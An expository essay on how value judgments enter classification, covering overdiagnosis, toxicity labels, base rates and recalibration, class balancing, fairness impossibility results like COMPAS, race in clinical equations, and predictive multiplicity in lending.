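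Cancer diagnosis has a similar problem, called overdiagnosis, in which doctors correctly identify a disease that would never have harmed the patient. In South Korea, after ultrasound screening of the thyroid became common, doctors diagnosed thyroid cancer about 15 times as often in 2011 as in 1993, while deaths from it hardly changed. Most of the extra diagnoses were correct in the sense that the cells met the definition of cancer. In 2016 an international group of specialists removed the word "carcinoma" from the name of one non-invasive thyroid tumour, partly to spare patients needless fear and treatment. A cancer detector trained on older labels would still classify that tumour as cancer.

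Naturalists hold that disease is nevertheless a matter of fact. The best-known version of this view is the biostatistical theory, which the philosopher Christopher Boorse presented in 1977. In this theory, each part of the body normally contributes to survival and reproduction with an efficiency typical of the species at a given age and sex. A disease is a condition that reduces this efficiency below the typical level. Whether a heart pumps less well than is typical is then a factual question.

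The naturalist theory of disease is especially persuasive about past mistakes. In 1851 the American physician Samuel Cartwright claimed that enslaved people who ran away had a disease, which he called drapetomania. A naturalist can say that Cartwright was wrong about the facts, because nothing in these people was failing to function, whatever slaveholders wanted. If disease were only what a society disapproves of, it would be harder to say that Cartwright had made a mistake. Naturalists also point out that ugliness, poverty and vice are bad but are not diseases, so anyone who defines disease partly by its badness has to add something to exclude them.

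Normativists, who think the concept of disease includes a value judgment, reply to the Cartwright case that a disease must be bad for the person who has it, and escaping slavery was not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts of Disease and Health*, which calls them constructivists, describes their further argument that disputed cases show a conflict between different groups' values, while undisputed cases may seem factual only because everyone shares the relevant values. Hardly anyone wants a broken leg, so nobody notices the value judgment in calling it an injury.

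Blood pressure is another difficult case for Boorse's theory. Most Americans over 65 have readings above 130/80, so these readings are typical for their age, yet doctors treat many of these people because high pressure shortens lives. The theory also requires a cut-off for how far below typical a function must fall to count as disease, and the spread of values in a population doesn't determine one.

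Engineers usually take hypertension labels from medical records, which reflect where doctors drew the line, so the labels aren't value-free. This holds even though naturalists may be right that hypertension is a risk factor rather than a disease, and that doctors can use values to decide whom to treat without using them to define pathology. A better response is to change the label. A model can predict a patient's blood pressure, or whether the patient will have a stroke within ten years, without anyone deciding where hypertension begins, although moderators have no equivalent measurement for toxicity.

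### From a fixed definition to a written policy

For almost a decade, many researchers measured toxicity with Jigsaw's Perspective API, a free service that scores text from 0 to 1. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that used or studied it. Jigsaw publicly defined a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave a discussion, but it instructed raters to treat either condition as enough. An insult that was unlikely to make anyone leave was therefore toxic under the instructions but not under the definition.

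The apparently factual part of the definition, about people leaving, fits the evidence poorly. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there. If "toxic" meant only "likely to drive people away", much abuse would not count, so the label must depend largely on the evaluative words in the definition.

Developers used Perspective to filter training data for language models, and researchers used it to grade the finished models. If Perspective wrongly flagged harmless posts in a dialect, filtering could remove them from a model's training data, and grading with the same tool could then miss the loss. Jigsaw also retrained Perspective without version numbers. When researchers rescored one well-known set of prompts, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. Researchers who treated a Perspective score as a plain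 measurement ran the risk that Alexandrova calls inattention, in which scientists fail to notice the value judgments they are making.

According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will shut down after December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users move to a replacement. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million texts so that others can still study it.

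Some newer classifiers take the label's definition as an input. In *Enabling Classifiers to Make Judgements Explicitly Aligned with Human Values*, Bang, Yu and colleagues (2022) trained models to judge a comment by a value stated in words. For example, a comment that stereotypes women's roles should be labelled sexist under the value that men and women are equally capable in any role, and not sexist under the value that certain roles suit one sex better. The best model chose the intended answer from "sexist", "not sexist" and "not applicable" 74% of the time.

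OpenAI released a more general tool, gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025. A developer supplies a written policy and a text, and the model returns a verdict with its reasoning (OpenAI, *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). For example, a gaming forum could write a policy on posts about cheating and revise it without retraining the model.

This resembles a proposal that the philosopher Ernest Nagel made in 1961 for keeping values out of science. As Alexandrova describes it, Nagel distinguished appraising, which means endorsing a standard and judging things by it, from estimating, which means judging how far something meets a standard, whether or not one endorses it. "If this is the policy, this post breaks it" is an estimate that even someone who detests the policy could accept. On this view, the values belong to whoever writes the policy, and the classifier only applies it.

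Alexandrova objects that this only moves values from one stage to another. Someone still has to choose the standard, and people make further value judgments as they apply it. A policy against "degrading" remarks uses another thick concept, so whoever applies it has to decide which jokes degrade someone. The policy's writer could instead ban a list of words, which people could apply without making value judgments, but the ban would also affect people who use a slur for their own group affectionately.

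Training helps to fill these gaps in gpt-oss-safeguard. OpenAI developed the approach by rewarding a model for matching the judgments of human experts, so the experts' reading of vague terms can influence verdicts under a policy that someone else wrote. A developer can also adopt OpenAI's values more directly by using one of the ready-written policies for protecting teenagers that the company released in March 2026 (*Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*, 2026). A developer who leaves the policy unchanged accepts OpenAI's view of what is suitable for a teenager, much as a hospital accepts a vendor's view when it keeps the default threshold.

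The model also makes mistakes in applying policies. According to OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), the larger version gave the right verdict on every policy at once for 46.3% of test items. This measure is strict, since a model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies, with unrelated errors, would score about 47%. OpenAI adds that the model's reasoning can contain language that doesn't reflect the policy it was given, so a developer who reads it may be misled about which standard the model applied.

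A written policy therefore shifts most of the value judgment to the person who writes it. Hartmann and colleagues make this point about similar models and add that people track prompt versions no more carefully than they tracked model versions. The shift is still an improvement if the platform publishes its policy. People can then argue that the model misapplied a particular clause or that the clause is wrong, whereas someone whose comment got a high score from Perspective could only guess what earlier raters had objected to.

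## How base rates are handled

Two clinics can define a disease the same way, use the same test at the same setting, and still have to interpret a positive result differently. In the 10,000-person example, 1% of people are ill and setting A has a positive predictive value of 8.3%. Suppose a specialist clinic uses setting A on 10,000 patients referred by family doctors, and 10% of these patients are ill. The test flags 900 of the 1,000 ill patients and 900 of the 9,000 healthy ones, so a flagged patient has a 50% chance of being ill.

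The base rate also affects which setting is better. At the screening clinic, moving from A to B avoids 39.6 false alarms for each extra miss. At the specialist clinic, the same move avoids 720 false alarms but causes 200 more misses, so it avoids only 3.6 false alarms for each extra miss. A doctor who thinks a miss is as bad as 9 false alarms should therefore choose B at the screening clinic and A at the specialist clinic, even though her values are the same at both.

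Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues (2026), in *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*, describe a contest that shows how much the base rate can affect a system's results. Eleven teams built systems to spot early cancerous changes in images of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet that slightly raises the risk of cancer. About 12% of the test images showed such changes. When set to catch 90% of these positive images, the best system had a positive predictive value of 32%, or about two false alarms for each hit. The organisers then resampled the images to give one positive for every hundred negatives, which is closer to what doctors see in routine check-ups. The same system's positive predictive value fell to 3.5%, or about 28 false alarms for each hit.

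### Moving a model to a new population

A model's scores reflect the base rate of the data it learned from, so a hospital that takes over a model from elsewhere has to correct them. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, give the correction, which is Bayes' rule again. It is simplest in terms of odds, where a probability of p has odds of p / (1 − p):

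new odds = old odds × [π / (1 − π)] / [π₀ / (1 − π₀)]

Here π₀ is the base rate in the training data and π is the base rate in the new population. Suppose a model trained at the specialist clinic gives someone a score of 50%, or odds of 1. At the screening clinic, the odds become 1 × (1/99) / (1/9) = 1/11, a probability of 8.3%.

The right value of π is the share of people who are ill among those the model will now score. This is a factual question, and a hospital can get it wrong. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) suggests estimating it from medical records or epidemiological research, and *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) treats it as an unknown to infer statistically. Godau and colleagues tested their approach on 30 medical image tasks. On the 24 with two categories, correcting the scores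 reduced errors by 25% on average, and calibration held up even when the estimated base rates were slightly off. Yet of 53 papers that used the same datasets, only one mentioned recalibrating a model. Skipping this step is mostly a mistake, since people would want the scores to be right however they weigh misses against false alarms.

The correction assumes that the model's inputs have the same distribution among ill people in both places, and likewise among healthy people. In practice they may not. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) reports that a test developed where disease is common typically has lower sensitivity and higher specificity where disease is rare. One reason is that patients at a specialist clinic may have more advanced disease, which is easier to detect. The 50% and 8.3% above are therefore simplified.

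Whether the base-rate correction is appropriate also depends on the direction of cause and effect. It suits tumour detection because a tumour changes how a scan looks. But if a bank opens a branch where more people default because incomes are lower, a model that already uses income will give higher risk scores there without any correction. Applying the correction would then count the difference twice.

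### Balancing the training data

Engineers who balance their classes deliberately change the base rate, setting π₀ to 50%. By the formula, a score of 50% then corresponds to a real probability of 1% at the screening clinic, so engineers who keep the 50% cut-off there are treating a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm. At the specialist clinic, the same cut-off would mean treating a miss as only 9 times as bad.

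van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, tested balancing on data from 3,369 women with tumours in or near the ovary, 20% of which were malignant. Without balancing, a logistic regression with a 50% cut-off caught only 31% of the malignant tumours and cleared 96% of the benign ones. Balancing raised sensitivity to about 70%, but so did keeping the original model and lowering its threshold to 19.2%, the share of malignant tumours in the training data. Specificity was also similar, at about 75%. The balanced models ranked patients no better, and they overestimated the odds of cancer roughly fourfold. If doctors had read those scores as probabilities and operated on everyone above 30%, the models' net benefit would have been negative.

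*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern after retraining models on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients, using three methods of balancing the classes. None systematically improved the ranking of patients, and all three generally made the probabilities worse. One model predicted undiagnosed diabetes, which 4% of people in the data had. Discarding healthy people until the classes were equal raised its Brier score from 0.027 to 0.184. The balanced model still ranked people as well as before, but its probabilities were far worse than giving everyone a 4% risk, which would have scored about 0.038.

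Researchers disagree about how much harm comes from SMOTE, a popular method that creates new examples of the rare class by blending existing ones. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) tested models built from many decision trees on five datasets. It found that SMOTE did little damage, that discarding common cases did a great deal, and that a single recalibration step could repair the damage. Andersen and colleagues' results agree only in part. On the diabetes data, SMOTE raised the Brier score of the same model only to 0.043. On data about deaths from sepsis, also with a tree-based model, SMOTE did as much damage as discarding cases. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) also cites simulations in which recalibration did not always work.

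Intharah and colleagues reviewed 71 studies of methods for unbalanced data and found that none reported a measure of calibration. If a study reports only sensitivity at the default cut-off, balancing will look like a technical improvement, although much of the gain comes from giving missed cases more weight relative to false alarms.

### Why error rates differ when base rates do

When a single model scores two groups with different base rates, a further problem arises that no correction can remove. It became widely known in 2016, when ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be right for both groups.

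Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both findings could be true and that the second largely explains the first. Let p be a group's base rate, PPV its positive predictive value, FNR its false negative rate (the share of true positives that the tool misses) and FPR its false positive rate (the share of true negatives that it flags). Out of everyone in the group, the tool correctly flags a share p × (1 − FNR). Since these hits make up a share PPV of all the people flagged, there are (1 − PPV) / PPV false alarms for each hit. Multiplying gives the false alarms as a share of the whole group, and dividing by 1 − p gives them as a share of the true negatives:

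FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. The table shows this for two groups of 1,000 people, each with a PPV of 70% and an FNR of 30%.

| | Base rate 20% | Base rate 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Would reoffend | 200 | 400 |
| Flagged and would reoffend | 140 | 280 |
| Flagged but would not | 60 | 120 |
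| Would not reoffend | 800 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 7.5% | 20% |

In the COMPAS data, from one Florida county, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. If positive predictive value and false negative rate were equal across the two groups, these base rates alone would make the false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The tool also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders, which widened the gap. Because the data measure reoffending by new arrests, some of the difference in base rates may reflect where police look for crime.

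Whether the gap harms people depends on what courts and agencies do with the score. If a high-risk rating adds a year to a sentence, then among people in the table who would not have reoffended, those in the group with the higher base rate serve an average of 1.5 months longer than those in the other group. But Chouldechova notes that some agencies use risk scores to decide who gets help staying out of trouble. In that case, the group with more false positives gets more unneeded help.

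Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that have no threshold. They considered three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- People who turn out positive have the same average score in both groups.
- People who turn out negative have the same average score in both groups.

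Call the average score of the positives x and that of the negatives y. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so p = p·x + (1 − p)·y, or, after rearranging,

p / (1 − p) = y / (1 − x)

If x and y are the same for both groups, the right-hand side is too, so the base rates must be equal. The only exception is when x is 1 and y is 0, which leaves the fraction undefined. The three conditions can therefore hold together only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that the conditions can nearly hold only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The theorem also applies to a judge who estimates risks without a computer.

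A court could equalize the false positive rates in the table by using a higher threshold for the group with the higher base rate. If the scores are calibrated, the court would then treat a false positive as worse, relative to a false negative, in that group than in the other. Some people would call this unequal treatment, and others would call it fair to a group that the police watch more closely. Neither view follows from the theorem, and Kleinberg and colleagues don't recommend which condition to give up.

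### Hedden's coins

The conflict would matter less if most of the conditions had little to do with fairness. *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) considers eleven statistical criteria and argues that fairness requires none of them, except perhaps calibration within groups.

The argument uses an imaginary case in which an algorithm predicts whose coin will land heads. Each person carries a coin labeled with its true chance of heads. The algorithm uses that number as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 50%. The people happen to be in two rooms, but the algorithm does not use this information. Suppose room A has 12 people with 75% coins and 8 with 12.5% coins, while room B has 10 people with 60% coins and 10 with 40% coins. On average, half the coins in each room land heads, so the base rates are equal.

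| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Share predicted to land heads | 60% | 50% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |

Every figure differs between the rooms, yet the algorithm seems perfectly fair, because it treats each person according to their own coin and no other algorithm could predict better. If it is fair, a difference in error rates does not by itself make an algorithm unfair, although Hedden allows that it can be evidence of unfairness.

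One reply is that predictions about people differ from the coin case. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, its authors accept that the criteria are not necessary for every system but argue that they may be necessary for many of those in use. The number on a coin describes only that coin, whereas a defendant's risk score comes from the records of other people who resemble the defendant in a few respects, and the defendant is not responsible for their conduct. A designer also chooses which features to record, and may choose ones that distinguish people well in one group and badly in another.

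The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes several further positions. Hu criticizes calibration, the criterion that Hedden does not reject. Even if a score is calibrated for Black and white defendants and for men and women, it will be miscalibrated for some other group unless it is perfectly accurate. Babic and Johnson King propose that fairness means caring equally about each group, and take unequal ratios of false positives to false negatives as initial evidence that someone does not. This evidence can mislead, since in the coin case the ratio of the two error rates is 3 to 1 in room A and 1 to 1 in room B, although the same rule applies to everyone. Lazar and Stone hold that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it at reasonable cost. The coin case doesn't count against this view, because nobody could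 improve the predictions.

Hedden has shown that an auditor can't establish unfairness just by comparing error rates. But the argument concerns predictions, which Hedden separates from the decisions people base on them. A court that accepts the argument still has to choose how many people to jail needlessly for each crime it prevents.

### Race in kidney and lung equations

A patient belongs to many populations, and doctors have long had to decide which to use for base rates. US law bars lenders from scoring applicants by race, but for decades doctors used race in equations that estimate how well organs work.

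Kidneys filter the blood, and doctors usually estimate the filtration rate from creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. In studies, Black participants had a higher measured filtration rate on average than other participants with the same creatinine, age and sex. A widely used equation from 2009 therefore multiplied the estimate for Black patients by 1.159. In the United States, patients can start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant when their estimated rate falls to 20. A patient whose estimate was 18 without the multiplier would have 20.9 with it, and so could not start building up waiting time until the disease got worse.

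In 2021 a task force of two American kidney organisations recommended a new equation that left out race. Inker and colleagues, who developed it, compared the old and new equations with direct measurements. The old equation had overestimated Black patients' filtration by a median of 3.7 units and other patients' by 0.5. The new one underestimated Black patients' filtration by 3.6 units and overestimated other patients' by 3.9, so it was no more accurate overall.

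This change helped many Black patients. The US transplant network told hospitals to recalculate waiting times, and by March 2024 more than 14,000 Black candidates had received extra waiting time, about two years on average. Because kidneys are scarce, other candidates moved down the list. The change also harmed some Black patients, because a lower estimate of kidney function can lead a doctor to reduce the dose of a useful drug or reject a living donor. Non-Black patients with early kidney disease may now be diagnosed later. Adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, makes estimates without race more accurate and shrinks the gap between groups, so better measurement can remove part of the conflict.

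Equations for assessing lung function raise a similar problem. To judge whether someone's lungs are healthy, doctors compare the amount of air the person can blow out with the amount expected for someone of that age, height and sex. Older equations also used race and gave a lower expected amount for Black people, so a Black patient and a white patient could blow out the same amount and only the white patient would count as impaired. In 2023 the American Thoracic Society recommended using the same equation for all races.

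Diao and colleagues estimated in 2024 that switching from race-based to race-neutral lung-function equations in the United States would increase diagnoses of one broad type of breathing impairment by 141% among Black people and reduce them by 69% among white people. Yearly disability payments would rise by more than $1 billion for Black veterans and fall by about $0.5 billion for white veterans. But a Black firefighter might also lose a job by failing a lung test, and a surgeon might refuse to operate on a Black patient with lung cancer. The old and new equations predicted symptoms and deaths about equally well, so accuracy gave little reason to prefer either.

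Polluted air and poor nutrition in childhood reduce lung capacity. If Black people have suffered more from both, the old equations counted the damage as normal by predicting lower capacity for them, even if those predictions matched real averages. The new lung equation leaves out race but still compares each patient with an average, and its developers had to decide how much weight to give each population in that average.

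### What statistics allow someone to believe

Some philosophers argue that using a group's base rate to form a belief about a person can wrong that person even if the belief never leads to a decision. In 1995 the historian John Hope Franklin, who was Black, hosted a dinner at a private club in Washington. A white woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. If 90% of the Black men in the building worked there, her belief that Franklin did too was probably true, but it still seems to have wronged him.

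Rima Basu argues that people can wrong each other by what they believe, and that a belief that risks doing so needs more evidence to justify it. Philosophers call this view moral encroachment, because it holds that moral considerations affect what it is rational to believe. Renée Jorgensen Bolinger defends a version about acceptance, which means treating something as settled when deciding what to do. In one of her examples, someone concludes that a Salvadorean man at a school is a janitor because most Salvadoreans there are janitors. Bolinger considers this an error in reasoning as well as bad manners, because the evidence isn't strong enough given the harm a mistake could do.

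Bolinger's version resembles the formula for a threshold. If mistaking a guest for a member of staff is 99 times as bad as failing to recognise a member of staff, nobody should treat a man as staff unless the probability that he is staff is above 99%. If the probability is 90%, the moral stakes make it wrong to treat him as staff, but they don't change the probability.

Georgi Gardiner replies that ordinary standards of evidence can explain what is wrong with such beliefs. The club's staff wore uniforms and Franklin did not, so the woman ignored evidence in front of her. Even without that evidence, a 90% chance that a man is on the staff means that one in ten is a guest, which may be too many to justify an outright belief about any of them. This reply explains many real cases, since people who rely on stereotypes often overlook what they could easily see. It is less convincing when the statistics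 are strong and there is no other evidence.

Most defenders of the view that beliefs can wrong people apply moral encroachment to outright belief but not to degrees of confidence. James Fritz and Elizabeth Jackson argue that the main arguments for the view apply equally to both. Franklin might reasonably resent a woman who was only 90% sure that he was there to fetch coats. But if moral stakes can change how confident a person should be, then a perfectly calibrated score could express a degree of confidence that nobody ought to have. A doctor who adjusted that score for moral reasons would also be misjudging how likely the patient was to be ill.

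## Choosing among models the data cannot tell apart

Suppose a bank has settled its label, costs, threshold and base rate. Several models may still fit its records equally well, and the bank may refuse different people depending on which one it uses.

*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) gives an example with 100 cases and two yes-or-no features. The cases could be past loans, each small or large and taken out by one person or two. The bank uses a linear model, which gives each feature a weight, adds up the weights and predicts default if the total is high enough. The table shows the four best linear models.

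| 25 loans of each kind | What happened | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, one borrower | Repaid | Repay | Repay | Repay | Default |
| Small, joint | Defaulted | Default | Default | Repay | Default |
| Large, one borrower | Defaulted | Default | Repay | Default | Default |
| Large, joint | Repaid | Default | Repay | Repay | Repay |

No linear model can get all four rows right. If being large and being joint are each enough to raise a loan's score above the threshold, a loan that is both must score above it too. Each of the four models classifies 75 loans correctly, any two of them disagree on 50, and all four never agree on the same loan.

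An agreed cost ratio narrows the choice from four models to two. Models 2 and 3 each approve 25 loans that default, while models 1 and 4 each refuse 25 that would have been repaid. The German credit data counts approving a loan that defaults as five times as costly as refusing one that would have been repaid, so models 2 and 3 cost 125 and models 1 and 4 cost 25. But models 1 and 4 are still tied on accuracy, both error rates and cost. The bank has to choose between wrongly refusing couples who want large loans and wrongly refusing single people who want small ones, and its records give it no reason to prefer either.

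In this example, adding a weight for large joint loans would avoid the tie, since the model could then fit all 100 cases. This works because the invented outcomes are perfectly regular. But real borrowers with identical records sometimes repay and sometimes default, and a more flexible type of model offers even more ways to fit the same data.

Researchers call this situation model multiplicity, or the Rashomon effect, a name the statistician Leo Breiman took in 2001 from a film whose witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) traces conflicting predictions to ordinary steps in development, such as the choice of dataset, features and type of model. Even the random seed, the arbitrary number used to start a training run, can change the prediction a person receives.

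### How many decisions depend on the choice

Marx and colleagues measured multiplicity in two ways. Ambiguity is the share of people who would get a different answer from at least one model that is nearly as accurate as the best. Discrepancy is the largest share of answers that would change if the developer replaced the best model with one of these nearly as accurate models.

Accuracy limits discrepancy. When two models give opposite answers about someone, one of them must be wrong, so they can't disagree more often than their error rates added together. If the best model is wrong 2% of the time and another is wrong 3% of the time, they disagree about at most 5% of people. Predictions of crime are far less accurate, so models that make them can disagree about many more people.

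The researchers used eight American datasets on reoffending and missed court dates, where the best linear models were wrong about a third of the time. They included every linear model whose error rate was within one percentage point of the best. Ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. Among 5,380 people whom COMPAS had scored, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy was 17%. For violent crime, 72.9% of African Americans could get a conflicting prediction, compared with 37.2% of white people.

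An ambiguity of 44% can exaggerate how arbitrary the predictions are, because a person counts as ambiguous if one model out of a vast number disagrees, even if all the rest agree. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, report more reassuring results for RisCanvi, which prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate whether inmates will return to prison after release. Using records of about 17,500 releases, they built 78 models with similar accuracy and similar gaps in error rates between groups. The models weighted the features quite differently, yet two chosen at random agreed on 91% of people, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70%. Most of the disagreements concerned people close to the threshold.

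These results conflict less than they seem to. About 30% of the Catalan inmates got different answers from at least two of the 78 models, which is within the range that Marx and colleagues found. The 78 models also came from a search with a time limit, which can miss rivals. When Marx and colleagues ran a quick search of 1,100 standard models on the COMPAS data, they found an ambiguity of 10% instead of 44%. Singh and Castillo suggest that agreement was also high because they accepted only models in which progress in rehabilitation never raises the risk score and error rates are similar across groups, conditions that rule out many rivals.

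They propose giving each inmate the lowest score that any of the 78 models assigns, on the legal principle that doubt should favour the accused. Among the 1,881 people released in 2019, this policy wrongly flagged 27.8% of those who stayed out of prison and missed 31.1% of those who returned. A typical single model had rates of 43.0% and 17.0%. The policy avoided about 200 false alarms but added about 77 misses, or 2.6 fewer false alarms for each extra miss. Adopting it settles the disagreement among the models by deciding, in effect, how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss.

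Models can also make the same yes-or-no predictions and still disagree about risk. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) shows two such models, one of which gives a person a risk of 9.3% while the other gives the same person 40.0%. Anyone who used the score instead of the yes-or-no prediction would judge that person very differently depending on the model.

*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes methods for bringing rival models' predictions closer together. It also cites the phrase that Black, Raghavan and Barocas coined in 2022 for the underlying problem, a "crisis of justifiability". A bank can usually defend rejecting an applicant by saying that its model is the most accurate available, but not if an equally accurate model would have approved them.

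### Johnson's argument from underdetermination

Philosophers call this problem underdetermination, meaning that the data fit several incompatible conclusions. In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, Johnson uses underdetermination in a five-step argument that values enter the design of any machine learning system with real uses, even if the engineers have no selfish motives.

1. Machine learning draws conclusions about new cases, which go beyond the data it has.
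2. Any finite set of data fits many incompatible conclusions.
3. Engineers therefore need rules of preference, which Johnson calls canons of inference. One example is to prefer simpler models.
4. Nobody can separate purely epistemic canons from the rest without relying on social or political values.
5. Values therefore enter the design of the algorithm itself, as well as its data and its uses.

The first three steps are hardly controversial, so the argument depends on the fourth. Johnson defends it in two ways, both drawn from Helen Longino's work.

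One defence concerns how people justify a canon. Scientists traditionally prefer theories consistent with accepted ones, while some feminist philosophers prefer novel theories because accepted ones have often ignored women. Johnson holds that choosing consistency over novelty is also a political position, since it favours the status quo. An engineer faces a similar choice between a simple model with a fixed form and a flexible one that can treat different kinds of people differently. To justify the choice, the engineer will probably have to explain what the program is for, which depends on social facts.

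The other defence is that a canon can absorb values from the setting where people apply it. American regulators approved the sleeping pill Ambien in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women. The trials did not account for average differences in metabolism, and about twenty years later researchers found that women were getting nearly twice the dose they should. Many still had enough of the drug in their blood the next morning to impair their driving. Johnson traces the mistake to a preference for simplicity in a society that treated the male body as the standard.

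The Ambien case supports a weaker conclusion than Johnson draws from it. A single dose for everyone was simple, but the assumption behind it was false, and a better trial would have shown this to people of any political view. Values help to explain why nobody checked for so long, but they aren't needed to explain why the dose was wrong.

### Sterkenburg's reply

In *Values in Machine Learning*, a draft dated December 2025, Sterkenburg objects that Johnson too quickly infers the presence of non-epistemic values from the need for some rule of preference. There can be epistemic reasons for such a rule, and Sterkenburg looks for them at three levels, from abstract theory to a working program.

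The most abstract is Bayesian inference, in which a person starts with a probability for each hypothesis, the prior, and updates it as evidence E arrives. For two rival hypotheses, Bayes' rule gives

p(H₁ | E) / p(H₂ | E) = [p(E | H₁) / p(E | H₂)] × [p(H₁) / p(H₂)]

If both hypotheses predict the evidence equally well, the first fraction on the right is 1, and the prior alone determines the odds between them. But a prior can simply express a belief about the subject, even one that goes beyond the evidence. For example, a chemist who sees one sample of a salt form a certain crystal may conclude that all samples will, because she believes that each crystalline substance has one characteristic form.

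Johnson could ask what justifies the chemist's belief, and then what justifies that justification. Sterkenburg grants that this regress may have no end, as David Hume argued about all reasoning from past to future. But political values would not end it either, so the regress gives no reason to think that they supply the missing justification. There are also epistemic arguments for the updating rule. For example, someone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability can be led to accept a set of bets that is certain to lose.

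At the second level, supervised classification, an algorithm picks from a menu of models the one with the fewest errors on the training data. Learning theory shows when this works. For a menu of M models and n training examples, a standard result is that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the chosen model's error rate on new cases exceeds the lowest on the menu by no more than

√(2 ln(2M/δ) / n)

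With 1,000 models, 10,000 examples and δ at 5%, the bound is 4.6 percentage points. With a million models, it is 5.9. The guarantee is stronger when there are fewer models to choose from, so engineers have an epistemic reason to restrict themselves to simple kinds of model. The guarantee assumes that the training examples are drawn independently from the population on which the model will be used.

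A small set of candidate models helps only if it contains a good one. According to the no-free-lunch theorems, no learning method does well in every possible world. Dotan argues from these theorems that engineers must rely on non-epistemic values. Sterkenburg replies that they can rely on knowledge of the problem instead.

An example of the third level is a program that Yann LeCun and colleagues built in 1989 to read handwritten digits from US zip codes. Its neural network detected the same small features, such as the end of a stroke, in every part of the image, because a stroke looks much the same wherever it appears. This design narrowed the set of possible models for a reason that concerned only the shapes of digits.

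Sterkenburg then concedes that social and ethical considerations plausibly affect the learning step, and doubts that this step can be cleanly separated from choices about the training setup and data. LeCun's team trained the network on squared error rather than the number of mistakes, because their training method needs a smooth function, and they had to choose starting values for the weights. No epistemic reason singled out these options, and convenience played a part. The training images came from mail passing through one post office, in Buffalo, so someone had to judge that they were representative enough. Sterkenburg's draft does not assess Johnson's other argument, which starts from the consequences of errors.

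The reply succeeds against step 4 as a general claim. Needing a rule for preferring one model does not show that the rule is political, and a convenient loss function is far from a moral judgment. But epistemic reasons do not always settle the choice. The guarantee of 4.6 points is that the chosen model will be close to the best, which is no reason to prefer one of several equally close models. In the loan example, models 1 and 4 are equally simple and equally accurate. The bank could toss a coin between them, but to justify making couples rather than single people bear the mistakes, it would have to appeal to fairness or profit.

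### Less discriminatory lending models

Suppose most of the people who apply alone are women. Model 4 would then wrongly refuse more women than model 1, with no gain in accuracy. The US legal doctrine of disparate impact covers such cases and does not require an intention to discriminate. The applicant first shows that a neutral-looking policy disproportionately harms a protected group. The lender then answers that the policy serves a legitimate business need. The applicant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that would meet the need equally well.

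*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that firms should have a duty to look for less discriminatory models, because multiplicity, the existence of many equally accurate models, means that such alternatives exist in nearly all cases. In *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) built a program that searches linear models for the one with the smallest gap between groups in how often creditworthy applicants are refused. The alternative must not wrongly refuse or wrongly approve applicants more often than the lender's model does, though a small increase is allowed if the lender's model is not linear.

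In one test, on data from the credit-scoring company FICO, the lender's model refused creditworthy applicants with short credit files 13.9 percentage points more often than other creditworthy applicants. The alternative cut this gap to 3.3 points. It also refused slightly fewer creditworthy people overall (50.9% instead of 52.3%) and approved slightly fewer who would default (8.6% instead of 9.6%). Lenders use a short credit file as a stand-in for several protected characteristics, though it is not one itself.

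Gillis and colleagues ran 18 such audits on three datasets and found an alternative every time. In 15 of them, the improvement held up on new data. Some gains were tiny because the original gap was small; in several audits of income predictions, it was below one point. On the German credit data, the search used only about 200 people and 56 features. Several of the alternatives it found rejected none of the creditworthy applicants among those 200, which suggests that they had fitted chance patterns in the sample.

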